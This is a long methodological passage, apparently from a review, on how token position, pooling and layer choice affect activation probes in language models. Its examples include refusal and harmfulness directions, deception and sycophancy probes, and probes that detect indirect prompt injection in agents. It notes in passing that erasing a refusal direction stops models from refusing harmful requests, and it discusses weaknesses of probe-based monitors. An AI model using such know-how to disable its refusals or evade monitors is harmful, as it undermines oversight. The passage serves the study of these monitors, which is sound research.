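The best-known case of reading two concepts at two tokens involves refusal and harmfulness. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that each of 13 open chat models has a single direction that controls refusal. Erasing it from the residual stream stops the model from refusing harmful requests. But models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so the direction could represent refusal, harmfulness or a mixture of the two.

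Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish the two concepts by comparing the last instruction token with the last prompt token. They chose these positions because models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens. The model has read the entire request at both positions, so any difference must come from how it has processed the request by that point.

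At each position, the researchers computed one cluster from harmful prompts that the model refused and another from harmless prompts that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to.

| Prompts | At the last instruction token, closer to | At the last prompt token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful prompts | accepted harmless prompts |
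| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless prompts | refused harmful prompts |

The activations group prompts by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model refuses them at the second. Alarming vocabulary is unlikely to explain the first result, because harmless prompts that models refuse often contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. Grouping by vocabulary would have put these prompts with the harmful ones.

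*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers nearby positions, including all the template tokens and the three tokens before them in Llama 2. Only the last instruction token showed the harmfulness pattern in every model. This is a little surprising, because the token before it can usually attend to nearly the whole request. It suggests that moving a probe by one token can change the result.

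The grouping at the last prompt token has another possible explanation, which the study acknowledges. The model may have misjudged the prompts that it handled wrongly, in which case that position could also represent harmfulness, but as the model finally assessed it. The steering experiments address this possibility. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm, to which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these typical answers:

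| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | added: Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | subtracted: No | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction moves the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction moves it towards "No". A single direction for both concepts would not produce this pattern. The bomb request matters most here because the answer for the cake was already "No", so the refusal direction might have had no effect on it.

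The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. But the harmfulness direction came from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the last prompt token, so neither the low cosine nor the steering results show how much of the difference comes from the concepts rather than the token positions.

### Separating the concept from the position

A crossed design reads both concepts at both positions, which gives four directions instead of two. It also needs all four kinds of prompt, because harmfulness and refusal are as strongly correlated as correctness and approval in the 1,000-answer example. If the average activation for each kind of prompt gets equal weight, the directions at a given position are

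harmfulness = ½[(refused harmful − refused harmless) + (accepted harmful − accepted harmless)]
refusal = ½[(refused harmful − accepted harmful) + (refused harmless − accepted harmless)]

The first formula compares harmful with harmless prompts while holding the model's decision constant, and the second compares refused with accepted prompts while holding harmfulness constant.

The following table uses invented cosines to show why two directions are not enough.

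| Comparison | Only position matters | Only the concept matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness with refusal, at the same token | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| One concept with itself, at different tokens | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Harmfulness at the last instruction token with refusal at the last prompt token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bottom row, the comparison Zhao and colleagues made, has a cosine of 0.10 in all three cases. In the first case, the model has almost the same direction for both concepts but stores it differently at the two tokens. The top row tests whether the concepts differ, and the middle row shows how much the directions change with position alone. Noise can lower any of these cosines, so each direction also needs a split-half check.

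The clustering experiment comes closer to a crossed design, since it covers both positions and uses prompts on which the two labels disagree. The main contrast between the clusters follows refusal at the last prompt token and harmfulness at the other position. But the clusters come only from prompts on which the labels agree, so each position has a single contrast rather than separate ones for harmfulness and refusal. The last prompt token could still contain harmfulness information along a weaker direction.

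The steering test has a similar gap. The model predicts its first word from the last prompt token, so almost any direction from there might favour particular openings, such as "No" or "Sorry". This would fit Zhao and colleagues' view that the refusal direction mainly represents surface features of refusal. A researcher could test whether the label or the position produces the effect by steering with a harmfulness direction from the last prompt token and a refusal direction from the last instruction token. If the harmfulness direction still moved the answer about the cake towards "Certainly", the concept would matter more than the position.

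There is good evidence that token position matters by itself. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) inserted a single harm-related word into a prompt and measured how the activations changed, using the same contrast (the prompt with and without the word) at the word's own token and at the last tokens before the reply. At the word's own token, 70–88% of the change was specific to that word, and the activations barely predicted refusal (a correlation of about 0.2). At the last tokens before the reply, a component shared across different words and associated with refusal dominated. In eight models, the shift along the model's own direction at these last tokens predicted the rise in refusals, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.77.

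*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computes a "harm direction" and a "refusal direction" as the same difference in means, on the same instructions and in the same layer, so they differ only in token position. The study rejects the harm direction as a comparator for the refusal direction. As a further check, it adjusts the harm scores to remove the influence of each prompt's last token. After adjustment, models trained on the same data recipe agreed about equally well on harm scores (a correlation of 0.74) and on refusal scores (0.73 to 0.80).

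*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also changes concept and position together. It compares harmfulness directions from instruction tokens with directions that separate successful attacks from failed ones, which come from later tokens. It reports weak cosine similarity between them and concludes that harmfulness and refusal are partially distinct. That may well be true, but the difference in position alone could also produce weak similarity.

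*HARC* (2026) finds that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B peaks around layer 12 and falls in layers 20 to 28. A researcher could therefore make the two concepts look more separate by choosing a late layer as well as different tokens. *HARC* also computes both directions at tokens in the reply, so they come from the same part of the conversation.

### Correctness before, during and after the answer

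Token position changes decoding scores as well as cosines. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They compared probes at the usual positions with probes at the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. They used a second language model to find these tokens in each reply, and chose the layer separately for each position on validation data. The table gives the AUROCs for two chat models on trivia questions, sentences with ambiguous pronouns (Winobias) and maths problems.

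| Position | Mistral-7B: trivia | Winobias | maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia | Winobias | maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| One before last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.18. Most of these gains are much larger than the selection optimism that re-estimation studies have measured in ordinary layer sweeps. Searching positions as well as layers adds to this optimism, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gains because the layers were chosen using validation data and the exact answer was best in all six columns.

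On trivia, Mistral's activations predicted correctness better before the answer than at the end of it, while Llama's did the reverse. Without results from the exact answer tokens, one could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two models. In the full sweep of Mistral's layers and tokens, the correctness signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the reply began, peaked at the exact answer and rose again near the end.

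A probe at the end of the question gives the same score to every possible answer, so it can only separate questions that the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. Within a single question its AUROC is 0.5, like that of the confidence score in Zhou and colleagues' example. This makes the end of the question a poor place to look for a difference between correctness and approval. An easy question makes both a correct answer and an approving user more likely, so one signal for "easy question" could predict both.

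A correctness probe may draw on different information for different examples, even at a single token. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models and four question-answering datasets. The researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called an example question-anchored if the prediction changed and answer-anchored if it did not.

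This sorting guarantees that blocking the question affects one group more than the other, so a separate test is more informative. The researchers deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored examples and stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored ones. This pattern held at the token before the exact answer, the last token of the exact answer, and the end of the reply.

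Question-anchored examples mostly involved well-known facts, on which the models were more accurate, while answer-anchored examples involved more obscure ones. For obscure facts, a probe may therefore detect something in the answer itself, perhaps how confident or typical it sounds, and users may approve of the same qualities. Correctness and approval could then appear to share a representation on obscure questions but not on familiar ones, even at the same layer and token.

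Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the common practice of probing only the last token of a statement. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until the word "Latvia", and the model may not carry that information forward to the full stop. They tested probes on 16 models and three datasets of true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, which are neither. Probes trained on the last token did worse when the researchers used the highest score from any token instead of the last token's score. Some also classified words such as "the" and "city" with high confidence, before the sentence had made any claim. The researchers' own method, which trains on all the tokens and learns which ones matter, performed about equally well under both scoring rules.

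The drop shows that a probe fitted to one position can fail at others. It doesn't show that the last token lacks information about truth, because the probes had done better there. Taking the highest score across positions makes the problem worse, for the same reason that picking the best layer inflates a result.

The study also finds that its directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. The method that uses all tokens produced less opposed directions than a probe trained on the last token. The choice of tokens may therefore affect whether truth and falsehood look like one concept or two, though the two methods differ in other ways. The angle also depends on the third class, statements about invented things, because each direction separates one class from the other two. If the three classes are equally far apart, the cosine between the true and false directions is −0.5 instead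 of −1. The result therefore shows only that statements about invented things don't lie on the line between true and false ones, not that a model has separate signals for truth and falsehood.

### Averages and other pooling rules

Averaging over tokens reduces noise but dilutes a signal that only some tokens carry. Suppose a reply has n tokens, each with a probe score that has independent noise of standard deviation 1, and that k of them score δ higher when the label is positive. The average is then kδ/n higher, with noise of 1/√n, so the classes are

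(kδ/n) / (1/√n) = kδ/√n

standard deviations apart. At a single token that carries the signal, they are δ apart. Averaging is better only if k is greater than √n, which for a 100-token reply means more than ten tokens. With δ = 2, the results are:

| Tokens with signal, out of 100 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the average | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.92 | above 0.99 |
| AUROC at one token with signal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

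Taking the maximum doesn't help much when only one token carries the signal, and gives an AUROC of about 0.62. In real models, neighbouring tokens have correlated errors, so averaging removes less noise than this calculation assumes.

The formula may explain why studies disagree about the best pooling rule. Averaging worked best at every layer in the hallucination study *Grounding Probes*, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results from a single well-chosen token. The research group EleutherAI found both outcomes in one project with two small Gemma models, at three layers each. Probes on the average were generally more accurate than probes on the last token for one collection of datasets, which includes news topics and product reviews, but the last token generally did better for another collection, called Neurons In A Haystack. A topic affects words throughout a text, whereas some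 properties in the second collection may depend on only a few tokens.

EleutherAI also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. On most datasets in the first collection, attention probes with eight heads (sets of weights) beat probes trained on the average over tokens. On the second collection, they were not clearly better than probes trained on the last token, although an attention probe could in principle put all its weight on the last token. Probes on the average did better with the LBFGS optimiser than with AdamW, and the eight-head attention probes beat them in every case only when both used AdamW. A comparison of pooling rules can therefore partly reflect how well each probe was trained.

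The largest comparison of these choices suggests that they can matter much less than the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 probes for deception. Each probe learned to distinguish a model instructed to be honest from one instructed to be deceptive, with the same factual statement supplied as the reply in both cases. The study varied the pair of instructions, the layer, the set of facts and the tokens averaged over, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

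| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Shares of variance exaggerate the contrast, because variance is measured in squared units. In Gemma, the typical effect of changing the instructions was about five times that of changing the layer and eleven times that of changing the tokens.

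These figures also depend on the options tested. The researchers generated 57 new pairs of instructions, some for different kinds of deception, such as bluffing and forgery. In Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 out of 42. The token options were the first five, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the template tokens, so no probe read only the end of the reply. A sweep from layer 1 to layer 42, or a comparison that included exact answer tokens, could have given layer and position larger shares. The analysis measures how well probes detect deception, but a choice that hardly affects AUROC can still change a cosine a great deal.

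Researchers can also select among instructions. The default instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets. A single instruction pair chosen on separate examples raised it to 0.721, and picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Part of that last gain comes from selecting on the test results, but probably not most of it. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On one dataset, where models lie under pressure about facts they know, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, which is too much for selection alone to explain.

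### When the text gives away the label

At some token positions, a probe can succeed mostly by recognising words rather than by using anything the model has worked out. Natarajan and colleagues left out the last five tokens of each reply for this reason. In "The blue whale is the largest mammal", the last words reveal whether the statement is true, so a probe might learn to detect truth instead of deception. Even without those tokens, the instruction to be deceptive comes before the reply, so information about its wording can be present at every token in the reply. This could help explain why the choice of tokens made so little difference to the results and the choice of instructions made so much.

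Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo*, measured how well a probe can do by recognizing words. They computed directions for seven kinds of harmful request at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and tested how well each direction separated new harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUROC was about 0.9 or higher even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. When a language model reworded the test requests to avoid the original vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The fully trained model still scored well on the reworded requests, so its directions capture more than vocabulary. Its score on the original requests could not have shown this, because a nearly untrained model scored almost as high.

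Rewording doesn't remove every clue. In a further test, Maruyama and Pace edited harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure. The untrained model then scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7. When they also paraphrased the harmless requests, the sentence structures no longer matched, and some early scores rose again.

Averaging over tokens makes it especially easy for a probe to recognize words. Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on the token itself (in models that don't add position information at this point), so a linear probe on the average adds up a fixed weight for each word. This makes it a word-frequency classifier, like the text-only baseline for sycophancy. At a template token, the starting vector is the same for every prompt, so a probe there scores exactly 0.5 until attention brings in information from other tokens. In the same early layer, two concepts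 with different typical vocabulary can therefore look separate under averaging but be impossible to decode at a template token.

The format of a prompt can also reveal its label. Tests of AI models often use a standard layout, such as multiple choice, that ordinary conversations lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* crosses whether a prompt is a test with whether it uses the standard layout in a 2×2 set, much as the crossed design does with concept and position. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the layout and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. Moving such a probe to another token would not fix this, because every token after the layout becomes apparent can contain the same information.

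## Rules for fixing the layer before the final test

Choosing a layer before looking at the final test scores keeps the selection from biasing those scores upward. Rules for choosing the layer differ in how much labelled data they need and which layers they tend to pick.

| Rule | Data needed to choose the layer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preset relative depth | none | the layer may be a poor one for this model or concept |
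| Best cross-validated score | labelled training examples | the layer may not suit new kinds of data |
| Earliest informative layer | labelled validation examples | with a weak signal, noise still decides |
| Peak in intrinsic dimension | unlabelled activations | the rule ignores the concept |
| Several layers combined | none, or labelled training examples | the result doesn't belong to any one layer |
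| Best score on the final test | the final test labels | the reported score is too high |

### A preset depth

One option is to use the same relative depth in every model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B for its deception probes. A later replication used the same relative depth (27.5%) in five smaller models. In a 32-layer model, that is about layer 9 (0.275 × 32 = 8.8).

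This choice uses no data from the new models, so it can't inflate their scores. The replication's probes averaged 0.88 to 0.91 AUROC on new examples from their own training dataset, but only 0.468 on other deception datasets. The low figure can't result from searching for the worst layer, though another layer might have transferred better. Bajwa and Poesio's own deception probes, trained on different data, were nearly perfect at layers 11 to 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models, so layer 9 may be slightly too early.

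For some concepts, the best depth varies too much between models for a preset to be safe. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* trained probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an attacker's instructions. The best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2 and 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3. A wrong choice lowered the score a lot in some models and only a little in others. At one token position, the best layer scored 0.926 and the average layer 0.718 in Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.976 and 0.948 in Qwen3-8B. The hallucination probes of Lee and colleagues lost only 0.011 when they used the middle layer instead of the best one.

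### The best cross-validated score

Bajwa and Poesio used the training data to choose the layer in their study of deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. At each of the 32 layers, they averaged the activations over the relevant tokens and scored a difference-in-means probe by five-fold cross-validation, keeping matched examples in the same fold. They chose the layer with the highest AUROC, or the earliest one if several tied.

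| Behaviour | Layer chosen | Cross-validated AUROC | Best AUROC on new kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 (two datasets) |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 0.879 |

The choice of layer doesn't inflate the figures in the last column, because the new datasets weren't used to make that choice. Those figures may still be slightly too high, since each is the best result from five probes.

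The rule also favours the kind of probe used to choose the layer. Bajwa and Poesio compared difference-in-means with logistic regression at layers they had chosen for difference-in-means, which they acknowledge as a mild bias. They also chose layers using averages over tokens, although the best sycophancy probe used only the last token.

A larger problem is that training scores may not show which layers work on new data. At the token position in Qwen3.5-9B mentioned above, the average AUROC across layers was 0.982 on the training data and 0.718 on new attacks. Layer 6 was best on the training data and layer 2 on the new attacks. When nearly every layer scores well in training, small differences between those scores are a poor predictor of which layer will work best on new data.

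### The earliest informative layer

An older rule is designed to favor early layers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) wanted probes that track the truth even when the model's output is false. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob".

The researchers trained their probes on Alice prompts, where the model's output matches the truth, so a high training score can't show which one a probe follows. They then tested the probes on Bob prompts where the two differ. On this test, an AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the truth, and 0 means it follows the output. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those in later layers were less predictable.

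Mallen and colleagues therefore call a layer l informative if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5)

and choose the earliest informative layer. The AUROCs come from validation examples of the same kind as the training data. If no layer qualifies, the rule falls back on the middle layer. This can happen only when every layer scores below 0.5, because otherwise the best layer itself qualifies.

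Take these invented validation scores:

| Layer | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.895 |

The highest AUROC is 0.90, so the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88 and the rule picks layer 12. Layer 10's AUROC is more than 95% of the highest, but it doesn't qualify because the rule applies the 95% only to the part above chance.

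With layers chosen this way, the best method, trained on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob questions, recovered 75% of the AUROC gap between a probe that had learned Bob's errors and one that had learned the truth. The rule uses no Bob prompts to choose a layer, but Mallen and colleagues based it partly on how well the middle layers had done on Bob prompts in these same models. Testing the rule on new models would remove that advantage.

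The rule does little to prevent picking a layer that scored well by chance when the signal is weak. Suppose the best stratified score for approval in the 1,000-answer example is 0.59. The threshold is then 0.5855, which is only 0.0045 lower, or about a tenth of the standard error of 0.043, so few layers besides the top scorer will qualify.

### A rule that needs no labels

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) choose a layer from the shape of the activations alone. They estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how its activations vary. For each example, they measure the distance r₁ from its activation to the nearest other activation and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. These two distances tend to be almost equal when the dimension is high. Under the estimator's assumptions, ln(r₂/r₁)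 averages 1/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension, so an average of 0.05 implies about 20 dimensions.

The dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects wording. Their rule has three steps:

1. Find every layer whose dimension is higher than that of its neighbours.
2. Reject a peak if the dimension, after dipping, rises at every step to the end of a fixed window (seven layers in most experiments) and finishes above the peak.
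3. Choose the earliest remaining peak, or the shallowest one if none remains.

The main label-based alternative was to choose the layer where the probe had the lowest validation loss. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers.

| Model and task | AUROC with the peak rule | AUROC with lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B, questions | 0.853 | 0.846 |
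| Llama-3.2-1B, questions | 0.706 | 0.711 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 0.771 | 0.712 |

The peak rule does about as well on questions and better on summaries. But validation loss rises when a probe's probabilities are badly calibrated, which does not affect AUROC, so a comparison with the layer that has the highest validation AUROC would be more informative. Token position mattered far more than the choice between these two rules. Reading activations at the end of the first sentence instead of the end of the answer raised the Llama-3.1-8B score on questions from 0.725 to 0.875.

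Because the rule uses no labels, it can't select a layer because the labels there happened to match the probe's errors. If the researcher reads correctness and approval from the same activations, the rule also selects the same layer for both, but it doesn't ensure that the layer is a good place to tell them apart.

### Combining layers

Researchers can also avoid choosing a single layer. Lee and colleagues average the predicted probabilities from the five layers with the best cross-validated scores:

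p(x) = (1/5) × [p₁(x) + … + p₅(x)]

Using five layers chosen by a search gave an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single layer that turned out to be best and 0.944 for an average over all layers. The gain over the best layer is tiny, but the researcher doesn't need to know which layer that is. Because the five layers were chosen by a search, their cross-validated scores are not a fair final test.

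*PARALLAX* (2026), another study of hallucination detection, instead joins the activations from 60, 70, 80 and 85% of the model's depth into one vector. Choosing the depths in advance avoids a layer search, but the probe has four times as many weights to fit. More layers don't always help. In the prompt-injection study, joining three adjacent layers of Qwen3-8B lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956.

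A combined probe says little about where two concepts separate, because its information about each may come from a different layer. The cosine is also harder to interpret. If u_l and v_l are the two concepts' difference-in-means directions at layer l, the cosine between the joined directions is

Σ |u_l| |v_l| cos_l / (|u| |v|)

so layers with long directions dominate. Suppose both directions have length 1 at layer 12 and length 3 at layer 20, with cosines of 0.2 and 0.8. The joined cosine is (1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.74, which mostly describes layer 20. *lmprobe*, an open-source Python library for training probes, rescales each layer by default so that layers with large activations don't dominate.

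### When the final test picks the layer

The documentation of *lmprobe* also shows how easily a user can choose the layer using test data. In version 0.10.3, the "Layer Sweep" example trains a probe at each layer, scores them all on the test prompts, and then passes the same prompts and labels to a function that returns the best layer. The example only demonstrates the commands, but a user who copied it and reported the best layer's score would be reporting the highest of 32 test scores.

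The page's toy test set contains two sentences, so a probe that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. If the probes at 32 layers guessed independently, the probability that at least one would score perfectly is 1 − 0.75³², or about 99.99%. The user can fix this by giving the function a separate validation set. The library can also choose layers from training data alone, for example with group lasso, which fits one probe to several layers with a penalty that pushes all of an unhelpful layer's weights to zero together.

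*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* openly uses final test data to choose which layer to report. It covers 92 combinations of agent instructions, task environment and attack, and trains its main probes on eight of them. The strictest test has 16 combinations in which all three elements are new. For each model, the study reports the layer with the highest AUROC on this test (0.934 to 0.979) and describes the layer as "selected descriptively". For practical use, it recommends choosing the layer on a small calibration set and fixing it before the final test.

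The best test score across layers can describe the strongest signal, but it is not a valid estimate of how well a monitor will work. It can also serve as a ceiling for judging layer-selection rules, which is how Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use it. Comparing it with the score of a method that did not get a similar search gives the probe an unfair advantage.

The distinction also matters when researchers reuse the layer. The prompt-injection study used its best layers in a defence that adds a warning to the model's reasoning when the probe detects an attack. The attacks came from the same two task environments as the strictest test. On Qwen3-8B, the defence reduced successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%. The choice of layer can't explain much of this reduction, because adding the warning at every turn, without a probe, reduced them to 3.6%. But the agent completed more ordinary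 tasks with the probe (69.1%) than with constant warnings (54.3%). That advantage depends on the probe, so choosing the layer on similar data may have slightly inflated it.

### Choosing a layer for two concepts

With two concepts, the researcher also has to decide whether to probe both at the same layer and which score to use for choosing layers. Each choice can distort the comparison in either direction.

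| Choice | How it can exaggerate separation | How it can hide separation |
|---|---|---|
| One common layer | a badly estimated direction lowers the cosine | one concept may be hard to read there |
| Each concept's own best layer | the difference in depth lowers the cosine | the best overall score may come from what the concepts share |
| Layer with the best stratified score | noise raises the score if the same data supply the result | a noisy choice may miss the best layer |

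In *SkillEval*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) give figures for how much performance is lost when every property is scored from the same layer. They used Qwen3.5-9B to score six properties of "skills", the instruction documents that AI agents consult for particular tasks. They fixed layer 16 in advance for all six and later compared it with seven other layers.

| Property | AUROC at layer 16 | Best AUROC at any layer tested |
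|---|---|---|
| Clear about when to use the skill | 1.000 | 1.000 (every layer) |
| Description matches content | 0.913 | 0.943 (layer 20) |
| Technically specific | at least 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Complete workflow | 0.701 | 0.719 (layer 8) |
| Explicit inputs and outputs | 0.721 | 0.735 (layer 20) |
| Covers possible failures | 0.889 | 0.992 (layers 4 and 8) |

For five of the six properties, layer 16 is within 0.031 of the best result. The true gaps may be even smaller, because the best results come from a search on the validation data. That data has 518 documents across six properties, or about 43 good and 43 bad examples of each, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of almost 0.06.

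The gap of 0.103 for coverage of failures is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't necessarily make layer 4 the better place to measure this property. Han and colleagues made some of the bad examples by deleting warnings and sections about failures, so a probe on an early layer might do well by detecting that those words are missing.

They also measured the average score difference between matched documents that differ mainly in one property. Like a stratified score, this measure holds other differences roughly constant. For at least four of the six properties, it peaked at a different layer from the AUROC. For coverage of failures, it was highest at layer 32, while the AUROC was highest at layers 4 and 8.

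The correlation between two concepts can make the difference between these measures much larger. Consider two layers in the 1,000-answer example:

| Layer | What the approval probe detects | AUROC for approval, all answers | AUROC for approval, correctness held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | approval, with some noise | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | correctness, perfectly | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A researcher who picks the layer with the best overall score will choose layer 20 and miss the separate information about approval at layer 12. More data would only make the researcher more certain to choose the wrong layer.

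Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probes show how little an overall score can depend on the distinction of interest. In their training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies are genuine agreements with a true claim, and the other 71% correct the user. The overall AUROC is therefore

0.71 × (AUROC against corrections) + 0.29 × (AUROC against genuine agreements)

As in the earlier comparison of sycophantic and genuine agreement, a probe that detected only agreement would still score well (0.855). Raising the AUROC against genuine agreements by 0.10 would raise the overall score by only 0.029, so the choice of layer depends mainly on how well each layer separates agreement from correction.

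Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not score sycophantic against genuine agreement separately, but their results imply a minimum for that score. The AUROC against corrections can't exceed 1, so the overall score of 0.940 at layer 19 requires at least (0.940 − 0.71) / 0.29 = 0.79 against genuine agreements. The probe was therefore detecting more than agreement in those data. On the arithmetic test, the best overall score of 0.879 implies a minimum of only 0.58, assuming the same mix of replies.

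Selecting the best layer separately for each concept works for decoding but not for comparing directions by cosine. Bajwa and Poesio's rule gave layer 12 for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy. A low cosine between those two directions could reflect the seven layers of processing between them rather than a difference between the concepts. To separate these explanations, a researcher can compute both directions at both layers, as in the crossed design for token positions.

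To find one layer that separates approval from correctness, a researcher could compute two stratified scores at each layer, one for approval with correctness held constant and one for correctness with approval held constant. The best candidate is the layer where the lower of the two scores is highest. The researcher would then report both scores for that layer on data not used to choose it.

### When labelled data are scarce

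Holding data back to choose a layer leaves less for training and testing, which can weaken the probe when the dataset is small. The prompt-injection probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.909 on the strictest test when trained on 256 examples, compared with 0.976 when trained on the full training set.

A researcher can choose the layer by cross-validation on the training set, then train the final probe on all of the same examples. Lee and colleagues point out that a sweep on held-out data requires the same probes at each layer and leaves fewer examples for training. Scoring all layers by cross-validation took them about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. They also found that a simpler probe limited to three dimensions beat ordinary logistic regression with up to 200 examples, so a small dataset may call for a simpler probe.

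The final test data still have to stay separate, and a single small test set can be very unreliable. In the replication of Apollo's deception probes, one split left about 17 honest dialogues for validation, and the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across random seeds. The replication switched to five-fold cross-validation.

The objection is strongest for the rare examples that distinguish two correlated concepts. Suppose a researcher has already trained the probes and has 500 correct answers left for testing, and users dislike only 50 of them. As before, no layer has information about approval beyond correctness. The table below compares four ways to use the answers and gives the typical error as a root mean square.

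| Procedure | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Report the best of 33 layers, independent errors | +0.09 | 0.09 |
| Report the best of 33 layers, errors correlated at 0.9 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| Choose the layer on half the answers, test on the other half | 0 | 0.06 |
| Test a preset layer on all the answers | 0 | 0.04 |

When the layers' errors are highly correlated, splitting the answers in half gives a slightly larger typical error than the biased method does, so the objection has some force. But the biased method errs towards finding separation, and averaging many studies that use it won't remove the bias. A preset layer does best here because no other layer is better. If the researcher expects layers to differ, nested cross-validation uses the data better than a single split, because all 50 disliked answers contribute to the final score.

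## Significance tests across layers and how to report a full layer curve

Scoring the chosen layer on untouched data gives a fair estimate of how well it works. Researchers often also want to know whether there is any signal at all, and many of them test every layer against chance. Suppose no layer contains information about approval beyond correctness, and a researcher tests 33 layers at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

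1 − 0.95³³ ≈ 0.82

If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the probability is about 15%, which is still three times what the researcher intended.

The individual tests can also be too lenient. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* ran its whole procedure on random numbers in place of activations. The AUROC of a cross-validated probe varied 17–31% more than the usual formula predicts, because each example's score depends on the labels in the other folds. Tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually had a rate of 7–11%, and a set of 24 such tests produced at least one false positive 83–95% of the time. Widening the standard error by 40% and correcting for 24 tests reduced this to 3% or less.

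### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 33 layers, a p-value must be below 0.05 / 33 ≈ 0.0015. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most 5% however the layers' errors are related.

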